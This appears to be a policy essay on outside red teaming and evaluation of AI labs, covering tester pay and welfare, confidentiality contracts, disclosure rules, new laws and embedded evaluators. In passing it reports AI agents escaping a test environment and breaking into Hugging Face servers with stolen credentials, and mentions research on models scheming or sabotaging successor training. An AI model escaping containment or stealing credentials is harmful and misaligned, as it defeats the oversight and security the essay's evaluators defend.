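On 26 November 2024, a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They included an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that they were volunteer testers protesting against what they called exploitative practices. Public access lasted about three hours before OpenAI shut it down, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

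The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners". TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* quotes their main complaint, that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid bug testing, feedback and experimental work for a company valued at $150 billion. A few would be selected through a competition to have their films screened, for minimal compensation. The artists believed OpenAI mostly wanted them for publicity.

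OpenAI rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). It said that taking part was voluntary and that the artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. If they did use it, they only had to do so responsibly and keep confidential details private. OpenAI also said that hundreds of artists had helped it set priorities for new features and safeguards.

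OpenAI had given visual artists, designers and filmmakers early access to Sora to get their feedback, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). Unlike Red Teaming Network members working on a project, the artists had no red-teaming assignment and received no fee.

OpenAI's defence is reasonable up to a point, because people who don't have to do anything are not employees. But OpenAI pays red teamers for the kind of help with safeguards that the artists gave, and the artists seem to have understood the programme as red teaming. Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction, a later account sympathetic to the protest, still describes the programme as a "red teaming" initiative. OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by offering free access to anyone who wanted to make films and, separately, a fee to those who agreed to test the safeguards.

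It is hard to tell how many of the artists felt exploited. Shibu reports in *Testers Leak OpenAI's New AI Video Generator* that 16 were behind the leak, out of the hundreds OpenAI mentioned. Some of the others may have been happy with free early access to an impressive tool. OpenAI apparently responded to the leak by cutting off all the early users.

### Psychological harm

Testing can also be unpleasant. Maarten Sap, a specialist in toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, told Murgia that he is queer and had tried "really hard" to get GPT-4 to persuade him to go to conversion therapy. GPT-4's responses opposed the idea, but if the attempt had worked, Sap would have been reading arguments aimed at himself. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can harm testers psychologically and are especially concerned about people from marginalised groups. Those people are often the best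 at recognising abuse of their own group, so a lab that recruits a diverse team may expose some of its members to more harm than others.

Researchers know little about how common such harm is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on red teamers and drew mainly on studies of content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. The most relevant data come from *AURA* (2024), for which Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people in content moderation, data labelling and red teaming in the summer of 2023. They also interviewed 22 workers and later held workshops with 14.

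Across the whole survey, respondents' sleep averaged 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. But people who spent more hours a week with harmful content slept worse, and so did those who worked longer without a break, though the correlations were moderate (0.36 and 0.43). The cause may have been the exposure itself or another feature of the more intensive jobs, such as pressure to meet targets.

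Only nine of the 67 participants did any red teaming, and four of those did it exclusively. The red teamers' median exposure was 15 hours a week, in stretches of an hour and a half a day, while most of the group spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then bringing that language back to the team.

Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red teaming, the worse they could feel about having made the model produce something harmful. They connect this with moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people act against their own values. In the workshops, however, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to recognise, although they strongly agreed that the work caused psychological and physical symptoms. None of them listed their role as red teamer, though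 one was a volunteer AI tester.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries a risk that moderation doesn't, because red teamers play the villain and help write the material, while moderators look at what others have made. They cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as evidence that pretending can be stressful. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when participants communicated with her only by text.

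This makes the argument plausible, but stress during an experiment is very different from lasting injury. The comparison with moderators also needs care. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators and write that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress. "Only" is an odd word to use with such a high figure, so the figure may be a mistake. They also mention contrary evidence from an earlier Anthropic study, in which red teamers reported feeling positive about the work when asked about their well-being.

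A typical outside expert has far less exposure than the people in these studies. Even the busiest GPT-4 testers worked about 40 hours over several months, which someone in Zhang and colleagues' survey might have worked in a week. The amount of exposure alone seems unlikely to cause most of them lasting harm. The risk is probably greatest for full-time contractors at data vendors and for experts in subjects such as child abuse, where a single image can be very distressing. Experts working alone at home also have no colleagues nearby to talk to.

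### Protections

Informed consent has to begin before a tester accepts the work. Zhang and colleagues recommend that job descriptions list the types of content involved and that workers learn about the possible psychological effects. One of their interviewees suggested asking new workers what they are comfortable with and offering alternatives. In a red-teaming network, a member could then turn down a project on sexual violence and still be invited to the next one. Otherwise, members who want to stay on the lab's list may accept projects they would rather refuse.

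Workers can limit their exposure by blurring pictures, turning them grey or muting the sound, although some of Zhang and colleagues' participants needed to see images unfiltered to judge them properly. Blurring does little for testers who work with text. Some red teamers used lists of prepared prompts instead, and one found it reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". But a lab that hires experts for their imagination can't have them use prepared prompts all the time.

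Time limits are easier to apply to everyone. They suit hourly pay, because the lab can set the hours and pay for breaks. They work poorly with prizes, because a tester who is close to winning $50,000 has a strong incentive to keep working late into the night, and the lab may not know.

Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to also cut the time people spend looking at undesirable content, but Pendse and colleagues worry that it will leave humans with the strangest and most disturbing cases. Both could happen, in which case testers would spend fewer hours reviewing content, but the content would be more disturbing.

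Pendse and colleagues borrow ideas from other professions for supporting testers after a session. Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character, and red teamers could similarly keep a separate username for testing. Testers could also meet to discuss how the work made them feel as well as which attacks succeeded. OpenAI's network, which promised members contact with one another between campaigns, could have provided such meetings at little cost.

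Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional help, but only 48 of the 67 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues describe a study of moderators in which distress was lower among those who talked to colleagues and those who had mental health services available, but not significantly lower among those who used the services. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek help, so this result doesn't show that the services are ineffective.

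Pendse and colleagues also suggest an organisation like an actors' union, which could negotiate health cover and paid debriefing time across companies. This could help contractors who move between labs' projects, though it would make little difference to a professor who tests models for five hours a year.

The labs promise much less in their own documents. Ahmad and colleagues call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial", but they don't specify what OpenAI gave its testers. OpenAI's call for network members covered pay and confidentiality but didn't mention distressing material or psychological support. The rules for Anthropic's current bounty cover rewards, access and confidentiality, and don't mention support either. Either company may offer more in private, but an expert deciding whether to apply would have to ask.

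## Confidentiality, publication and disclosure

OpenAI has published much more about confidentiality than about support for its testers. In its call for network members, OpenAI warned that red-teaming work would often fall under a non-disclosure agreement or "remain confidential for an indefinite period". It also noted that it had published many earlier findings in system cards and blog posts. Members could therefore expect OpenAI to publish some of their findings, but OpenAI would choose the wording and timing.

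Organisations that assess OpenAI's models sign such agreements too. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

### What the contracts cover

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test models before release. The terms for individual members of the network may differ.

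The agreement defines confidential information broadly. It covers anything the tester learns through the work about OpenAI's products, techniques, research, customers or finances, as well as her own results and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester who finds her contract too strict therefore can't show it to a journalist or compare it with a colleague's. As described earlier, she promises to use confidential information only in her work for OpenAI. The promise doesn't cover information that is already public through no fault of hers, that she can show she already had, or that she received from someone with the right to share it.

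A publication clause gives some of this back to the tester, but only for non-commercial uses. She needs OpenAI's written approval of her text and can't reveal confidential information without advance permission. The published part of the clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limits on its grounds for refusal. OpenAI left out some of the clause, so the full contract may include both.

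Under the same clause, the outputs of models that OpenAI hasn't released are confidential, and so is anything the tester discovers by using them. The rule depends on whether the model is public on the proposed publication date, so a launch can remove this obstacle. But it applies separately to each version and snapshot, and the public never gets helpful-only models or early checkpoints that OpenAI went on to change. Read literally, the rule keeps results from those versions confidential after the launch. The testers with the deepest access are therefore likely to have the most findings that they can't publish freely.

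Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt also lets researchers publish, without OpenAI's approval, non-commercial work based on the generally available version of a model. If a law or court requires disclosure, testers may comply but must try to limit what becomes public and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

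The excerpt with the time limit probably comes from a different agreement than the others. It refers to the tester as a "Receiving Party" or "Researcher", while the others use "Supplier", and it is the only one that contains the term "Proprietary Information". The two-year limit on confidentiality may therefore not apply to every assessor.

### A flaw in an unreleased model

In March 2027, a hospital pharmacist testing an unreleased OpenAI model notices that it sometimes confuses milligrams with millilitres when a parent asks in Portuguese about a child's medicine. She reports the error and also wants to write about it in a pharmacy journal, because pharmacists in Brazil and Portugal will soon meet parents who have followed the model's advice.

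For now she can tell only OpenAI. She can't warn her colleagues or other labs, even though those labs' models may well have the same problem. If she asked another lab's model the same questions, she would be drawing on knowledge from OpenAI's model that she has promised to use only for OpenAI.

OpenAI launches the model in May. The pharmacist's transcripts came from an earlier checkpoint, so they remain confidential after the launch. She then repeats her questions on the public product, using her own account, and finds the same errors. What she can publish depends on which agreement she signed.

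| What she wants to publish | Under the publication clause | Under the agreement with the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Her March transcripts, before the launch | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Only with OpenAI's written approval |
| Her March transcripts, after the launch | Only with permission, because the public never had that checkpoint | Only with approval, until March 2029 |
| The errors in the public product | Only with approval, if the test counts as part of her work for OpenAI | Freely, in a non-commercial publication |
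| Her March transcripts, in April 2029 | Only with permission, since the excerpt has no end date | Freely, apart from any trade secrets |

The pharmacist's most useful right is to publish errors she finds in the public product, because readers care most about the model they can use. This right also differs most between the agreements. She could argue that the publication clause doesn't cover a test she runs on her own account and in her own time, because it isn't part of her work for OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that she knew where to look only because of that work, so a cautious pharmacist would ask for approval.

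An AI model can be outdated within two years. OpenAI's o1 was new in 2024, and by autumn 2026 the company had reached GPT-6 Astra. By spring 2029, a warning about a model from 2027 would be mainly of historical interest.

OpenAI might fix the error before the launch and mention it in the system card, which would make the article much less important. The contract works badly if OpenAI decides the error is too rare to fix and takes months to answer the pharmacist's request, because she then has to choose between keeping quiet about a danger to children and breaking a promise.

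### Arguments about secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working universal jailbreak, or a model's instructions for growing a pathogen, could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. This justifies withholding the prompt and the answer, but a tester can still report that the safeguards failed or how many hours she needed to defeat them. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI similarly left out details useful to attackers but disclosed how many submissions had exceeded its risk thresholds.

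Labs also need time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call for much more disclosure than labs now allow, but accept that early publication is riskier when several companies' models share a flaw. The need for time justifies delaying publication, but the publication clause lets OpenAI veto it. In its own September 2026 principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks only for time to fix problems before publication. A contract could give the lab, for example, 60 days, with an extension if the flaw is unusually dangerous.

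Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A lab has good reason not to show prototype safeguards to someone who is free to publish the details, so a tester who refused every restriction would probably see less. METR (2026) used a compromise that seems workable in its report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies. It tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself.

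A company could keep a fact out of METR's report but couldn't change METR's judgement. Readers have to trust some conclusions without seeing all the evidence. That seems a reasonable trade-off for access to internal models, and much better than letting a company block the whole report.

The main argument against giving labs control over publication is that they can disclose selectively. A lab that commissions ten assessments might approve the seven reassuring ones within a week and spend four months discussing the three troubling ones. If the model launches in the meantime, the public sees only the seven reassuring reports, all of them accurate. This can happen without the lab intending it, because troubling reports usually contain more sensitive detail and give its lawyers more to worry about.

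Readers can't correct for unpublished reports if they don't know how many assessments a lab commissioned. The lab could solve much of this problem by listing in the system card every outside assessment it commissioned and stating whether each report is public and, if not, why. Such a list would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker or a competitor.

OpenAI's review has not prevented all public criticism. METR said publicly that it had relatively little time to test o3, and OpenAI has described serious flaws that government testers found in its products. These cases show that OpenAI tolerates some embarrassment, but they are weak evidence about how often it refuses approval, because the public wouldn't normally hear about a refusal.

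A tester who hopes for another project may also soften her draft before she submits it, even if OpenAI approves every report it receives. A contract that listed the permitted reasons for refusing approval would help a little, because she would know that harsh but accurate criticism wasn't one of them, but the lab could still stop offering her work.

### Researchers without a contract

A researcher who signs no agreement can avoid these restrictions but has to use the public product. Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by independence. First-party evaluations are done inside the company, second-party evaluations are done under contract with it, and third-party evaluations are done without a contract. By this definition, members of a red-teaming network are second-party testers, and so are many of the organisations that OpenAI calls third-party assessors.

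Third-party researchers in this stricter sense risk breaking the company's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a study of seven leading AI developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms did not, for instance, allow researchers to jailbreak systems like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to US national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

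In July 2023, many of these companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI found that, more than a year later, some companies rewarded researchers for finding security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research. People who test ordinary software for security flaws have better protection than people who evaluate AI, including voluntary promises from companies and legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for similar protection for AI evaluation.

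The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. In Longpre and Appel's version, the company publishes rules for testing and takes no action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke them. This would help a researcher who uses a script to send a model 5,000 prompts. Many terms of service prohibit "automatic data collection" or "reverse engineering", and a company could interpret either phrase broadly enough to include such testing.

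One worry is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Published rules partly address this, because anyone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to hurt people would be breaking them. But a company watching its traffic can't easily tell whether an account that asks about nerve agents belongs to a criminal or a chemist, so it will sensibly suspend the account before investigating. A promise not to sue doesn't restore the chemist's account, so she also needs a quick way to appeal.

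A safe harbour would do little to help the pharmacist disclose her March transcripts, because the contract she signed to get access to the unreleased model would still bind her.

### Standard flaw reports

Even researchers with legal protection may not know what to report, when or to whom. According to Longpre and Appel, many therefore report nothing, while others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The 2025 paper they summarise, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws.

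The form has fields for the system involved, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. It also has tags that help a company decide what to fix first. For a flaw in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel recommend that the researcher also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer.

The pharmacist would make her report much more convincing by stating that nine of her 200 questions in Portuguese led to dangerous answers. An engineer who got a few harmless replies would then know not to close the report.

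Longpre and Appel also want a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to every company affected, including those that build products on someone else's model. A researcher would write only one report and wouldn't need to guess which products used the flawed model. The danger is that the centre would hold a large collection of unfixed jailbreaks. It would need very good security, and it might be wise to keep the most dangerous biological findings out of it.

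Labs have moved towards some of these proposals. Longpre and Appel complained that companies often limited their bug bounties to security flaws and that many offered researchers only an email address. OpenAI's March 2026 public bounty covers safety and abuse problems, and Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks. But a bounty is narrower than a safe harbour because it covers only the problems a company has chosen to pay for. It can also come with confidentiality terms, as Anthropic's does.

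### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality also affects the employees who deal with outside assessors. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

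Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) described a four-page letter that the three published on 8 October. They denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model.

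Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

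OpenAI disputed their account. In a statement reported by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. But the dismissals could affect outside testing even if they were justified. An assessor relies on employees to explain strange results and to mention documents it didn't know to request. If employees aren't sure why their colleagues were fired, many will answer only exactly what they are asked, and the assessor may never learn what it missed.

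Before work starts, a lab could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing with the assessor on what its contact person may share and who decides in unclear cases. The contact could then speak freely within those limits, and the lab could more easily show that someone had crossed them.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it included METR in its pilot of embedded assessments.

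### What laws require

For years, labs could choose how much to disclose about outside testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act, which also rely mainly on companies' own reports about their risks.

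Under such rules, a lab that uses no outsiders has to admit it, which may be embarrassing enough to change its behaviour. But a lab could report that "external experts" took part whether it used 100 people for four months or two people for an afternoon. To judge the testing, readers need to know who the testers were, what access and how much time they had, and whether they can publish.

The EU's code of practice gives examples of adequate access, which include access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's publication clause would keep results from that version confidential after a launch. Better access could therefore give the lab and regulators better evidence while the public learns little more.

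Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. It closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

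According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), a large developer has to publish a safety framework, update it every year and cover third-party evaluations in it. The Act also has rules on access for the audit and on the reporting, retention and publication of its results. The publication rules should make selective disclosure harder, because a developer can't keep an unfavourable audit secret, but their effect will depend on how much detail the published results contain.

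A compliance audit is also different from red teaming. An auditor might check that a lab ran the outside tests it had promised and kept proper records of them, but she needn't test the model herself. A lab whose framework promised very little outside testing could pass its audit by doing only that much. The audit would be most useful for checking things that testers can't see, such as whether their findings reached the people who decided on the release.

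The Act also protects whistleblowers, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these protections, and the confidential channels for reporting, as being for employees. They may not cover outside testers under NDAs, who may need them more than employees do because a lab can stop using a tester without firing her.

### Federal commitments

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, and some of these are secret too. In August 2026, companies agreed to a framework that lets the government review frontier models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to them. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the list of partners than for test questions, which a lab could use to train its model to pass if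 they were public.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a separate public accord at the White House. They agreed to use outside evaluators and to have an independent board committee review their progress. The administration announced no means of enforcement, although President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping the standards low.

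Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a company could even hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and state what they left out. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her criticism is fair, because financial auditors have had such rules for decades.

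Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start before there are standards for them to check. That could be useful if the companies ask them for advice, but an auditor who helps write the standards will be less independent when later judging whether the company meets them. The companies set no date for finishing the audits, and none of their dated commitments covers publishing the results.

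## One-off, recurring and embedded involvement

An outside test covers a model at one moment, and the lab usually keeps changing the model afterwards. The lab can rerun an expert's prompts after each change, but when she leaves, it loses what she knew but didn't report, such as which attacks nearly worked.

Suppose the housing lawyer who found an invented court case in the spring returns in the autumn to test the next model, which no longer invents cases. She remembers how the old model defended its mistake, so she presses the new one in the same way and finds that it cites real decisions that don't support the tenant's argument. A lawyer new to the work might find this too, but she would probably spend much of her first hour learning that the model is fluent and usually right about notice periods.

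Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues more broadly for continuous involvement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a model may already have done harm inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can check by prompting the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place where staff use the model. Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

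Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if labs accept this argument. The argument is still convincing for models that act on their own inside a company, but it matters much less for invented court cases, which do little harm until the public can use the model.

Labs can involve outsiders in four main ways, which differ in more than the number of hours.

| Arrangement | Hours | Memory of earlier models | Freshness of view | Dependence on the lab |
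|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single engagement | 10 to 40 per person for GPT-4 | None, except by chance | High | Low, unless the tester hopes for more work |
| Standing pool | As few as 5 to 10 per member each year | Only among members the lab calls back | High if the lab rotates members | Low to moderate, since the lab decides whom to call |
| Long-term partner organisation | Often weeks per model, over several models | Good while the same staff stay | Falls as methods become routine | Moderate to high, since the partner needs early access |
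| Embedded assessors | Six weeks to four months on site in OpenAI's pilots | Potentially the best, with the lab's own records to consult | Most at risk, since assessors may absorb the lab's assumptions | High, since the lab controls the building, the computers and the contacts |

### Five hours a year

OpenAI designed its Red Teaming Network to replace one-off engagements, but members could still have little involvement. In its 2023 call for members, OpenAI said they might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, adjusted to their schedules, and shouldn't expect to test every new model.

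The lower figure, five hours, is half what the least busy GPT-4 testers in Murgia's interviews had spent. If a member needs an hour to read the instructions and learn the interface, she has four hours left, which is enough to check a familiar problem or explore one new idea. In 2026, OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, among others. A member who took part once that year would have missed at least two of these models, and the next one she tested might have had little in common with the one she remembered.

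When experts work so few hours, it matters more that the lab brings the same people back. But OpenAI planned to choose members for each project based on fit, and to favour new perspectives.

These two rules have opposite effects on how often members return. If a lab picks 20 people at random from a pool of 200 for each campaign, on average only 20 × 20 ÷ 200 = 2 people from one campaign will also be in the next. If the lab also favours people it hasn't used before, the number could easily be zero. But if the campaigns need biosafety specialists and the pool has 25 of them, a lab that picks 16 at random each time, the number who tested ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, will get about ten of the same people in two campaigns. Members in narrow fields may therefore return often, while a sociologist or a teacher is called once or never.

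OpenAI was still drawing testers from the network two years after the call, but its reports on image generation, ChatGPT Agent and Sora 2 don't show whether any member worked on more than one of these products.

The question can't be answered from Murgia's interviews either, because they cover the GPT-4 round, which took place before the network existed. A member's account of returning to test a third model, or of waiting two years for a first invitation, would be more useful here than another count of testers and countries. OpenAI could also publish the share of each team that had tested an earlier model without revealing anything confidential.

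The promised discussions between members might have preserved knowledge despite high turnover. For example, an experienced member could tell a newcomer that a model's safeguards tend to fail late in long conversations, without sharing any prompts. This would work only if the NDAs allowed such advice and if people giving five hours a year were willing to use some of that time for discussion.

### Familiar testers and fresh eyes

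A returning tester can compare model versions, which a newcomer can't do without access to the old model. She also works faster and knows whom to ask when something looks odd.

After an outside expert tests a model, the lab's engineers train the next one to resist the attacks she reported. If she tries similar attacks the following year, she will find that the model has improved, but it may have improved mainly against her methods. A newcomer with different habits could get past its safeguards in an afternoon. It is also harder to write a damning report about people one has met every week for a year.

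New testers have an advantage because they don't know what the lab considers normal. A pharmacist who has never seen a chatbot recommend a dose may be alarmed by an answer that regular testers no longer notice. But she may also report problems the lab already knows about.

OpenAI's preference for new perspectives is therefore reasonable when the goal is to find unknown risks, but less so when it is to check whether fixes have lasted. A lab that can recruit both new and returning members could put some of each on every team and record which group finds each serious flaw. If the new members keep finding flaws that the returning members miss, the lab has relied on the same people for too long.

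### Partners that come back

Organisations can retain more knowledge between tests than individuals can because they keep notes, software and several people who worked on the last model. OpenAI has had a recurring relationship with the US government's testing institute, now CAISI, since at least 2024. Altman said that year that the institute would get early access to the company's next frontier model, with the aim of improving evaluation methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The institute tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026.

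UK AISI tested the same two products and GPT-5. Its repeated rounds of attack and repair in 2025, described earlier, are the best evidence that a long engagement is worth the effort. Because it stayed for months, UK AISI could attack the repaired system and find out how much harder it had become to break, whereas a single engagement would have ended with a list of flaws. When it returned for GPT-5.5, it also knew from experience how OpenAI's layers of protection had worked together a year earlier.

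Continuity should also be valuable in OpenAI's Global Physician Network. Psychiatrists have to use their judgement to rate how well a model answers a suicidal user, so if a lab asks different psychiatrists each time, it can't easily tell whether a change in ratings reflects different answers or different raters.

Apollo and OpenAI had also worked together before Apollo's staff moved into OpenAI's offices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint studies of training meant to prevent scheming, how models behave when they are aware of oversight, and whether they come to favour the preferences of the system that grades them over those of users. Each study gave Apollo a better idea of what to ask for next.

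Anthropic has used METR in a similar way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that METR had reviewed several of its Risk Reports over the previous year. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but publicly disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed.

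An outside partner can still lose the knowledge it has built up through repeated testing. Anthropic ended one run of pre-release tests in September 2026 simply by not giving UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Staff also leave, sometimes for the lab they used to assess. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni about their dismissal, mentions that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo and that Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI. The lab gains employees who understand outside testing, but the testing organisation loses their experience.

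### The promises of September 2026

After details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with a similar pledge on 12 September. According to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), he promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found.

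Ten days later, OpenAI said more vaguely that outsiders would assess its models during training as well as before launch. It said it might bring them into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had done before. It was talking to groups including METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not name a partner or set terms of access.

OpenAI gave more detail in a document published the same day. Much of it concerns safety cases, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*. A safety case is a structured argument that a company adequately manages the risks of some activity, and it states the assumptions and remaining risks. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence holds up and whether its teams follow the conditions they set themselves. It expected several assessors to take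 different parts of the work according to their expertise.

Giving each outside assessor one part of a safety case is a sensible way to divide technical work, but an assessor who sees the evidence for that part may not discover that the most important problem lies in another assessor's part. Employees have a broader view because they hear about other projects at lunch and can read about them in the evening.

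### Anthropic's evaluators

The first firm Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consultancy. The choice is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the scheme. Constantin reports that Anthropic was to pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already had the largest customer deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote that funding for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. A month later, it listed independence among evaluators' needs and said they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

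METR fits that description much better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes more of the terms. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction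 was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are strong on paper, but deep access does not always let the public see the evidence. METR's first large publication after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

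For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it had described in October. The two sets of terms may belong to different agreements. METR made good use of the rights it had, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that other experts might have interpreted differently.

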